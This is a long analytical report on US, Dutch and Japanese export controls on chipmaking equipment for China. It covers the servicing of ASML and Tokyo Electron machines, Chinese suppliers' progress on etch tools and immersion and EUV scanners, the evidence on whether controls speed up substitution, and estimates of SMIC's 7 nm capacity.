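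But demand soon recovered. In its video on the first quarter, ASML (2026) reported that the weakness in immersion had reversed and that it expected to sell nearly as many immersion scanners worldwide as in 2025. At that point it forecast total sales of €36 to 40 billion. The total forecast later grew while China's expected share stayed at about 20 percent, so ASML's expected Chinese sales rose by more than €1 billion between April and October. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. China's share of Lam's sales also fell and partly recovered, from 43 percent in September 2025 to 26 percent in June 2026 and then 35 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam says that American licence rules have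 reduced its Chinese revenue, so controls partly explain its figures.

Five Japanese companies (Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco) sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, 12 percent less than the year before and the first fall on record, according to Nikkei figures cited in TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). The fall was nearly 20 percent for Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, which make the machines that build circuits on the wafer. Advantest and Disco, which specialise in testing and packaging equipment, reported growth.

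Chinese chipmakers did not simply stop buying. China's chip-equipment market was almost unchanged, at $49.55 billion in 2024 and $49.31 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, an industry association, as reported by ifeng. Chinese toolmakers took a growing share of it, helped by a government requirement that new production lines buy more than half of their equipment at home. The switch to domestic suppliers is therefore probably the largest cause of the Japanese decline in etch, deposition and cleaning machines. It can't explain much of ASML's decline, because China still has no commercially viable immersion scanner of its own. Fouquet told reporters that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but Chinese chipmakers' continued orders for ASML's scanners suggest that they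 agree with him.

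## Can Chinese factories keep their foreign machines running?

Chinese factories have kept their foreign machines running so far. ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain machines at advanced Chinese factories, including models they may no longer sell there. American companies have needed a licence for this work since October 2022, but the factories they left kept producing. The effect of ASML and Tokyo Electron having to leave too is harder to judge, and would probably differ between scanners and etch and deposition machines.

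### What maintenance involves

An immersion scanner runs day and night, and many of its parts drift or wear out. Its light comes from an excimer laser, which sends an electrical discharge through a gas up to 6,000 times a second. The discharges contaminate the gas and erode the electrodes, so engineers refresh the gas often and occasionally replace the whole discharge chamber. They also clean the parts that hold the film of water in place, because a bubble or particle causes a defect in the printed pattern. To recalibrate the scanner, they print test patterns, measure how far each one landed from its target, and adjust the stage and lens to correct the error.

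Calibration matters most for advanced chips. A drift of 1 nm narrows a 20 nm gap between two wires on a 7 nm-class chip by 5 percent, but narrows the wider gaps on a 28 nm chip by only about 2 percent. A poorly maintained scanner would therefore probably become useless for AI chips well before it stopped printing.

The plasma in an etch machine eats away the rings and liners around the wafer. A deposition machine coats its own walls as well as the wafer, and the coating eventually flakes off. To service either machine, technicians open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts and run test wafers until the results are back to normal. A factory has far fewer scanners than chambers, and many of the chambers do similar work, so it can usually spare a chamber for a while.

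Advanced machines typically need servicing at least every six months, according to *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a 2023 brief from the Danish research institute DIIS. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the work as constant, with ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at the factories. Both can be right if the six-month figure refers to major scheduled services and the ChinaTalk description includes daily upkeep.

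Servicing is also a large business. It brought in €8.2 billion of the €32.7 billion in sales that ASML reported worldwide for 2025, counting upgrades to installed machines. China accounted for 29.1 percent of total sales that year, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and for about a third of machine sales. The difference implies that Chinese customers spent somewhere above €1 billion on servicing and upgrades. (The 29.1 percent also puts China's total spending with ASML in 2025 at about €9.5 billion, less than the €10.9 billion that a full third would give. The fall expected in 2026 is then about 6 percent instead of 18.)

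### Who may service an advanced factory

American law bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese factories without a licence. It also limits what "US persons", who include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, may do to support foreign-made machines there. ASML lists this among its business risks, because it can't send American engineers to some places where it can send Dutch or Chinese ones.

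The US government has tried for years to get the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar limits. Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan* reported that in March 2024 Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said he was looking into the servicing of machines that China had bought before the controls. Six months later the United States was still trying to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines in China, according to Fortune (2024).

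Dutch law regulates servicing by controlling what crosses the border. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, told parliament that exporters have needed a licence since 1 September 2023 for specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed machines, and that the government extended this to the older immersion scanners on 7 September 2024 (Klever (2024), in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). The foreign ministry confirmed in a statement carried by the trade journal AJOT that the requirement applies even if ASML sold the machine before the rules existed. An engineer who already lives in China and fits an unlisted part seems to need no Dutch licence.

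In written answers to the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025), the foreign ministry accepted that a scanner can't work without certain parts that anyone may export freely. The ministry said controlling these parts would achieve little because they are less advanced and easy to buy elsewhere. Nieuwsuur had found shipments from ASML in 2024 to five Chinese customers with links to the defence industry. One was an SMIC subsidiary in Beijing, and another was SiEn, which the Select Committee on the CCP places in Huawei's network. A third, a military research institute, received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine. Experts consulted by the programme called the part crucial. ASML would not discuss customers but told Nieuwsuur (2025) that the items were older, generic parts and materials that need no licence.

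Less is known about Japan. ChinaTalk reports that the Japanese government, like the Dutch, lets its companies service machines in Chinese factories, including ones they could no longer sell there. Fortune reports that China has threatened to retaliate if Japan tightens its chip controls further, which gives Japan a reason to be cautious.

### Has the Dutch government refused any servicing licences?

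There is no public record of a refusal, though in 2024 one seemed close. That August Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply parts for them, which were due to expire at the end of the year (van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). Without renewal, some machines would be out of action by early 2025, according to Techzine's *Will the Dutch buckle under U.S. pressure to further restrict ASML?*

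Klever told parliament that October that requiring a licence does not mean refusing one, and that officials weigh each application by the goods, their stated use and the user. In 2025 ASML said it would keep providing maintenance in China and expand its Beijing centre, according to Pandaily's *ASML: Upgrading and Expanding the Beijing Local Maintenance Center*. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants servicing banned, complained in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) that ASML was still providing maintenance in China. Sjoerdsma (2026), the current trade minister, told parliament in June that the Netherlands still judges applications case by case and that export control is not an export ban.

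The Dutch government probably renewed or replaced most of the licences. It may have refused some, or attached conditions, without this becoming public. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 licences for civilian goods with possible military uses in the five years to October 2025, for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan combined. That total covers every kind of product, and the ministry does not disclose refusals, so it is very weak evidence about scanners. The government is known to have withdrawn only one ASML licence for China, around January 2024, and that licence covered new machines.

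The Dutch government could tighten limits on servicing without writing a new rule. Some of its licences are "global" ones, which cover a series of deliveries and expire after a year, and 55 of these were active for China in October 2025. The government has also told parliament that it can revise earlier decisions (Tweede Kamer, 2024). There is no sign so far that Dutch or Japanese limits on servicing have noticeably reduced China's supply of AI chips.

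### Would the machines stop within a year?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's advanced foreign machines would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. CNAS claims only that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running. Neither source explains how the experts reached their view, and ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop completely.

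If the toolmakers left, Chinese factories could hire the people who already service their machines, probably at higher pay. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ASML tells its investors that customers may do more servicing themselves or find other suppliers, though it is referring to customers everywhere, not specifically in China. But ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for difficult jobs, and a factory could not easily replace them.

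A shortage of parts is a bigger problem than a shortage of skilled staff. An experienced engineer can't repair a laser without a new discharge chamber. How long a factory could keep finding parts depends on the type of machine.

### After the American engineers left

The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when new US rules forced American toolmakers to stop supporting advanced Chinese factories. DIIS wrote in 2023 that SMIC could no longer get equipment serviced for its processes at 16/14 nm and below. If machines need a major service every six months, SMIC's American machines have been due for about eight since the rules took effect.

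SMIC's advanced production continued anyway. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, and SMIC now makes the processors for Ascend chips. DIIS points out that SMIC removed its 14 nm process from its website, but this is weak evidence of lower output, because a company under sanctions has reason not to advertise its most sensitive work.

For etch and deposition, the one-year forecast looks wrong. Either someone kept the American machines working or SMIC replaced them fast enough to continue production. But no one has published output figures for the affected factories before and after the withdrawal. Breakdowns and lower yield may have cut their output by a tenth, or by a third, and we couldn't tell from the chips on sale.

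SMIC also had help that a wider ban would remove. Tokyo Electron could still service its own etch and deposition machines and sell SMIC unlisted ones, and ASML maintained the scanners. American companies could still supply some goods under licence, and SMIC may also have had a stock of spare parts. The American withdrawal therefore shows that a factory can keep some of its machines running for four years without their makers' support while other foreign companies maintain the rest.

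If Tokyo Electron also left, the factories would have to maintain nearly all their foreign etch and deposition machines themselves. They would probably lose output, because more machines would stand idle while technicians improvised repairs. They could fall back on Chinese machines, which ChinaTalk judges to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though perhaps slower. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese toolmakers could quickly replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. This suggests a few costly years for the factories, with advanced production continuing at a lower level.

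### Scanners without ASML

Lithography has had no such test, because ASML has never stopped servicing its scanners in China. According to ChinaTalk, their failure could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, since no Chinese scanner could replace them. How quickly they would fail depends largely on the parts.

Light sources are among the easier parts to replace. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton both make them, so a ban would need Japan's cooperation to work, even for Dutch machines. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might also be able to supply them. Unauthorised copies of simpler components, some based on leaked designs, are widely traded. The optics are much harder to replace, because an unauthorised workshop is unlikely to match the lens of an immersion scanner.

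The many immersion scanners that Chinese factories stockpiled in 2023 and 2024 would partly offset any decline in the machines' performance. A factory can repair one scanner with parts from another, at least within the same series. It could also move its best-maintained scanners from 28 nm production to AI chips. The 7 nm-class lines need the most accurate machines, so any decline would affect them first, but they would presumably also get priority for the machines that still worked.

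A gradual loss therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop. Suppose a fifth of the scanners failed beyond repair each year. After one year 80 percent would still work, and after three years about half. That would seriously limit China's AI chip production in the long run, but much less in the first year. No one has published an estimate of the real failure rate, which could be far higher or lower.

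Russia offers a rough comparison. In 2024 Dutch members of parliament asked about a news report that Russian factories were making chips for weapons on old ASML machines, and that at least 170 spare parts for such machines had entered Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The ministers could not confirm the number or the contents of the shipments (Klever and Veldkamp (2024), in *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga (beiden VVD)*). If the report is right, old scanners can keep running for more than two years after their maker stops supporting them. An immersion scanner doing 7 nm-class work tolerates much less error than the old machines in Russia, so the comparison is more useful as evidence that spare parts get past export controls than as a forecast for SMIC.

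### Would a ban teach China to manage alone?

The MATCH Act, an American bill, would ban servicing, among other things. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dassen has a stake in the matter, since the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CNAS replies to this kind of argument that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines they buy and help to service.

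Both arguments seem to overrate how much repair work teaches. Replacing a scanner's laser chamber doesn't teach someone how to make its lens. China has had a strong incentive to build its own advanced scanners since the Netherlands stopped licensing EUV exports in 2019, and it still has no commercially viable immersion scanner. A servicing ban would add little to that incentive. It would mostly push Chinese companies to get better at repairs and at copying spare parts, which they could do sooner than build a scanner.

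Dassen's argument is stronger in etch and deposition. Chinese toolmakers already have machines to sell, and a factory that can't get a Tokyo Electron machine repaired has one more reason to buy theirs. Those toolmakers would gain the revenue and daily contact with an advanced production line that they need to improve.

The effect of a ban would also depend on how much warning China got. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States acted alone, and Chinese factories would have the same 150 days to stock up on spare parts.

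## Can other suppliers replace the Dutch and Japanese machines?

Chinese toolmakers can already replace many of Japan's etch, deposition and cleaning machines in factories that make older chips. They can't yet replace ASML's immersion scanners, although the first few Chinese immersion scanners went to factories for testing in 2026. Chinese toolmakers are much further from making a usable EUV scanner.

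### How much equipment China buys at home

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of China's chip-equipment market vary widely. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) gives the China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 35 percent for 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024. TrendForce has also reported 13.6 percent for 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 23.2 percent, up from 8 percent in 2021, and projects 39 percent by 2030. For 2023, CSIS calculated 9.6 percent by value, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent.

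The toolmakers' revenues fit Yole's figure better. In a Chinese market of $49.3 billion, Yole's 23.2 percent share would be about $11 billion and the association's 35 percent about $17 billion. Tom's Hardware reports 2025 revenues of 27.1 billion yuan over nine months for Naura, the broadest Chinese supplier, 12.4 billion yuan over the full year for AMEC, an etch specialist, and 4.2 billion yuan over nine months for Piotech, which makes deposition machines. With the nine-month figures scaled up to a full year and $0.9 billion added for ACM Research, a cleaning specialist, the total is roughly $9 billion. Some of that revenue came from equipment for other products, such as solar cells. Smaller Chinese companies also sell machines, but they would have to add about $8 billion to reach the association's figure. The association may be counting machines instead of their value, which would give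 more weight to cheaper ones.

All the estimates show the domestic share rising quickly, partly because of the government's 50 percent rule for new production lines. New factories must meet the required share to get a construction licence, TrendForce analysts explain in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). But scanners make up well under half of a factory's equipment bill, so a factory could meet the rule and still buy every scanner from ASML.

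### What Chinese machines do in production

The shares in the table below are the association's 2025 figures, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). That breakdown has no separate figure for cleaning machines or for tracks, which coat wafers with resist and develop it.

| Step | Chinese makers | Use in production | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
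| Etch | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | Mostly 28 nm and older, and memory | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC, SiCarrier | Mostly 28 nm and older, and memory | Over 40% |
| Resist coating and developing | Kingsemi | Mostly older nodes | No separate figure |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Mostly older nodes | No separate figure |
| Measurement | SiCarrier, AMEC | Mostly older nodes | 25% |
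| Lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | 90 nm and older, and packaging | 18% |

Toolmakers usually advertise the most advanced node a machine might serve, which can be several generations ahead of the node where it is actually used. For example, Catenaa's *China surpasses targets in domestic semiconductor equipment production* reports that a "5-nanometre-grade" AMEC etch machine has entered validation at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It also reports that Naura supplies over 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, and that Piotech supplies 30 percent of one type of deposition machine at the memory maker YMTC. Catenaa is a weak source, but this contrast between validation and daily use fits what better sources report. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds steady gains at older nodes in cleaning, etch and deposition, and only early examples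 of tools capable of 7 nm.

Chinese suppliers have still made substantial gains. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). ACM Research expects sales of up to $1.18 billion in 2026. Some of this growth came from low prices. Gross margins fell at Naura and AMEC in 2025 as Chinese suppliers undercut one another for orders that used to go abroad.

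The number of Chinese machines in use on SMIC's 7 nm-class lines is not public. SMIC probably uses some, since American companies have been shut out of those factories since 2022. But it can also still buy unlisted machines from Tokyo Electron, so its advanced production doesn't prove that the Chinese machines are good enough.

Chinese factories can still buy Tokyo Electron tracks for their immersion scanners, so they have little reason to risk using domestic ones. If Japan extended its export controls to tracks for DUV, the Chinese supplier Kingsemi would gain customers immediately, but the factories might well lose yield until Kingsemi's tracks caught up.

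The most precise measurement instruments are still mostly foreign, according to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei, showed about 30 machines at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, including some for measurement. The Dutch and Japanese controls on inspection and overlay instruments, which took effect a month or two later, therefore cover a step where China had few good substitutes.

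### The Chinese immersion scanner

SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002, was China's main hope in lithography for two decades. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, it has sold only i-line scanners in steady numbers. These scanners use 365 nm light and are a generation older than DUV, and most of SMEE's tools went to packaging lines. Tom's Hardware describes SMEE's 90 nm dry scanner, the SSA600, as in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. That overlay is about six times coarser than the 2.4 nm at which the Dutch and Japanese controls begin.

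DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE showed a new generation of scanners in November 2026 and claimed that over 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing models are Chinese. SMEE also said the models were moving into volume production. A high domestic share of parts helps protect against further controls, but it does not measure how finely or accurately the machines print.

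The more serious challenger was Yuliangsheng, a start-up founded in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in September 2025. The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, a tracker from a German think tank that studies China, warned at the time that volume production can come years after testing.

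In July 2026, a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and was mass-producing immersion scanners (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong (another contract chipmaker) and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five and that factories are validating them for 28 nm chips.

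Five machines is a small number to call "mass production." ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion scanners a year, and China bought 70 percent of them in 2024, or about 90. Even if Aishengna's machines worked as fast as ASML's, its plan for 2027 would supply only a little over a fifth of the capacity of those 90. Reuters' source said Aishengna's scanners need further testing and are far from matching ASML's.

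In theory the Chinese scanner could make 7 nm-class chips by multi-patterning, but in practice this depends on its overlay accuracy, which Aishengna has not published. Many critical components still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and supply delays have held output to about five machines. The Japanese government could therefore slow the programme by restricting exports of these parts.

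### Why lithography is behind

An etch chamber has to do one thing well, and a factory can spread the work among many chambers. A scanner's lens, laser and wafer stage must all be accurate at the same time, because their errors add up in the printed pattern.

The lens is probably the hardest part to copy. It is a tall stack of large glass elements, and the combined error of all their surfaces must stay around a nanometre or less. A maker can't polish a surface more accurately than it can measure it, so it must also develop the measuring instruments. Zeiss, which supplies ASML, had decades of commercial experience before it built lenses for immersion machines. China's optics suppliers grew mostly out of universities and state research institutes, and have far less practice at making the same lens repeatedly.

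The laser must produce light of almost exactly one wavelength, because glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts and even a slight spread blurs the image. It must also hold that wavelength and a constant energy through thousands of pulses a second, for months. China may be catching up faster on lasers. The bank UBS points to a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

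The stage carries the wafer under the lens. ASML's fastest immersion scanners print 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds, and each wafer takes about a hundred separate exposures. The stage therefore has roughly a tenth of a second to speed up, sweep the wafer past the lens in step with the moving photomask, and turn round for the next exposure. During the sweep, it must stay within a nanometre or so of its intended path, and the film of water between the lens and the wafer must not form bubbles. A slower stage would be easier to build, but the factory would need more scanners for the same output.

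Even a well-designed scanner improves only by printing wafers in a busy factory, where engineers learn which defects come from the scanner and which from other steps. TrendForce considers the lack of this feedback the critical barrier for Chinese toolmakers at advanced nodes. ASML worked so closely with TSMC on EUV that a TSMC director called them "one team". Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic scanners for as long as they could buy ASML's, which give better yields. The licensed sales of the NXT:1980i to older factories have therefore probably also held back the Chinese scanner makers SMEE and Yuliangsheng, even though these sales look like a gap in the Dutch controls.

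### When a Chinese scanner might be good enough

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm might be in large-scale commercial use. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype comparable to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di eight years after those machines, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. The same intervals counted from 2025 give 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on SMEE's early history, gives 2032 to 2038.

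UBS is more optimistic and expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years of September 2026. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can mass-produce scanners for 28 nm chips long before its scanners are accurate enough for 7 nm.

The mid-2030s estimate may still be too late. It is based only on the record of ASML, which had to discover what worked, while Chinese engineers can study ASML's published research and take apart its older machines. They also have state money and increasingly capable AI to help with design and software. However, ASML had better suppliers and more experienced customers than Chinese toolmakers have. This matters little for the next two or three years, because on either forecast China's supply of 7 nm-class chips will depend on the scanners ASML has already delivered.

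### Chinese work on EUV

China completed a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation published that December. The machine generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

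A Chinese EUV machine still needs much work, including a stronger light source. ASML's machines produce about 600 watts of EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts by a related method. Since exposure time depends on how much light reaches the wafer, a machine with a sixth of the power would print far fewer wafers an hour, even if everything else worked. The machine must also use mirrors instead of lenses, because almost every material absorbs EUV light, and the mirrors' surfaces must be even more precise than those of the optics in an immersion scanner.

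China's prototype EUV machine may produce a few working chips by 2030, but they would have little effect on the supply of AI chips. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020. AI Futures Project adds that gap of 12 to 14 years to the date of the Chinese prototype and estimates that China will reach the same stage between 2037 and 2039. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV tool is unlikely within a decade.

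Obtaining one of ASML's own EUV machines would be a shorter route for China than finding a replacement, and this possibility came under discussion in June 2026. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed one of the machines could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about proof. Unnamed officials claimed to have indications of exports of EUV-related equipment but declined to share evidence, citing its sensitivity.

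The allegation that an EUV machine reached China is hard to believe as it stands. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. ASML builds few of them and argues that it would notice if one moved. ASML has an interest in denying a breach, but the American government had an equally strong interest in producing evidence and has published none. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea. If a machine did reach China, it would probably be more useful to engineers taking it apart than to a factory running it without ASML's parts.

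### Used machines and other foreign suppliers

Nikon, the only foreign maker of immersion scanners besides ASML, can't replace the Dutch machines. It had 1.3 percent of the world market in 2024, against ASML's 98.7 percent, and Japan's controls cover its more accurate models.

There are no reliable figures for sales of used scanners. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which is close to what ASML's sales shares imply for immersion scanners alone. Compared with those imports, China would have to buy dozens of used machines a year to change its capacity much. Used etch and deposition machines matter less to the controls because Chinese factories can buy many of the same types new, from Japanese or Chinese suppliers.

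### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Dassen objects that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors, and many critics say the same of the controls as a whole. Evidence that Chinese toolmakers grew after 2022 is not enough to support this argument, because they would have grown anyway. The dispute is over how much of the growth the controls caused.

Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks the controls did less to spur China's equipment industry than critics claim. In 2015, well before the controls, China set targets of getting half of all equipment for 90–32 nm chips from domestic suppliers by 2020, and of having a Chinese immersion scanner by 2025 and a Chinese EUV scanner by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American rules. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though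 slightly more slowly after 2021. Allen adds that, without any export controls, China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them.

This evidence shows that China would have tried to replace foreign machines even without the controls, but it is weaker on whether the controls sped up that effort. Percentage growth usually slows as companies get bigger, so a small slowdown after 2021 doesn't rule out an acceleration due to the controls. The eight companies also don't include SMEE or Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries, and Allen acknowledges that Huawei's absence could be important. SiCarrier was founded in 2021, the year after Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories, and Yuliangsheng in 2022. If the controls sped up any work, it was probably at companies like these.

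In another CSIS paper, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich side with the critics. They argue that American restrictions have "turbocharged" efforts to replace American tools in Chinese factories, which benefits suppliers in China and third countries. Applied Materials, which loses sales because of the controls, helped to fund the paper. (RAND, an American research institute, funded Allen's.) Reinsch and colleagues mainly discuss rules that the United States imposes alone, and their proposed remedy includes incentives for allies to adopt joint controls. Their argument is therefore a poor one against the Dutch and Japanese rules, which make it harder for other foreign firms to take over American sales.

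YMTC's experience suggests that fear of controls can matter as much as the controls themselves. American suppliers provided about half of its equipment before the 2022 restrictions, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese machines. But it had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology as early as 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it. Relaxing the rules would probably not reverse such a decision.

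The best causal evidence comes from an older American rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. It had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. In simplified form, their equation is:

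$$y_{ft} = \beta \,(\text{restricted}_f \times \text{after}_t) + \theta_f + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

Here *y* is an outcome such as research spending for firm *f* in year *t*, and β is the extra change in *y* after 2007 among firms that had imported restricted products. The θ terms control for lasting differences between firms and yearly changes in each county *c*. The full version also controls for each firm's earlier growth and patenting.

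The rule cut the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 percent and from all countries together by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Relative to the comparison group, research spending at these firms rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their related patent applications by 361 percent, but from a very low base. They went from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

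The results are good evidence that losing an import makes firms do more research, though some of them are fragile. When the economists matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, patents still rose clearly, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The supplier result has a particular weakness because the economists knew who supplied whom only from 2014, and a company that had developed a substitute by then was more likely to appear among the suppliers.

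Firms can also patent inventions without being able to build working machines. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the others, so their extra research did not make up for the lost imports, at least by 2013. The 2007 rule covered a broad mix of products, many of them presumably much easier to copy than a lithography scanner.

The mechanism that Liu and colleagues found probably applies to etch, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese toolmakers were ready to take the orders. Chinese suppliers have their smallest share of purchases in lithography, where the controls are strictest. One would expect the opposite if restrictions were the main driver of progress. The controls may still have brought the first Chinese immersion scanner forward by a few years, but in the meantime SMIC has had to make its AI chips on ASML's machines.

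## How much advanced chipmaking capacity do SMIC and Huawei have?

Estimates of SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class chips around the end of 2025 range from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 45,000. Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei add little capacity so far. China already has enough immersion scanners to make more than 45,000 of these wafers a month if it used them for nothing else. Scanner shortages therefore probably limit output less than shortages of other machines and SMIC's choice of products.

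### What the Mate 60 Pro showed

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone, on 29 August 2023. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* recounts how the research firm took one apart and confirmed that SMIC had made the processor with N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm chips with immersion DUV, and TSMC was doing so in volume by 2018, although many commentators had assumed that such chips required EUV.

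SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Mining chips are easier to make because they lack the dense blocks of memory that a phone processor needs. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights expected SMIC's capability at that point to be "very limited". The Mate 60 Pro later showed that SMIC could make a complicated 7 nm chip well enough for a flagship phone.

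Huawei's sales plans are a better guide to production volume than a teardown, which shows how a factory made a chip but not how many it can make. CSIS reports that Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new processor in 2023, and that analysts close to its suppliers expected 60 million in 2024. CSIS assumes that a wafer holds 550 of these processors, and its industry sources put the yield at about 50 percent. On those figures, 60 million phones need about 218,000 wafers a year, or 18,000 a month, which is far more than a laboratory line could make.

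The phone provides almost no evidence about the effect of the Dutch and Japanese controls, although people often cite it as proof that export controls failed. An advanced wafer spends two or three months in the factory, so SMIC must have started making the first processors before Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rules took effect after the phone's launch. SMIC had also been developing N+2 since at least early 2020, and it already had most of the machines it needed from its 14 nm lines. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between such nodes. The phone is better evidence that the American rules of October 2022 came too late to stop SMIC from making 7 nm chips.

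### The competing estimates

SMIC's advanced production began at two factories in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2. In 2023 an industry source told CSIS that together they could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm, about a third of them at 7 nm. Other sources expected the total for both nodes to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. CSIS noted that no public data existed on SN2, the 7 nm factory.

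The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the highest figures for SMIC alone. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at "7nm and below" at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this a conservative estimate.

Nikkei's figure is less than half as large. In February 2026 its sources said that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SMIC makes most of these wafers, according to All About Industries' *Chinese chip companies plan deep expansion of modern manufacturing technologies*.

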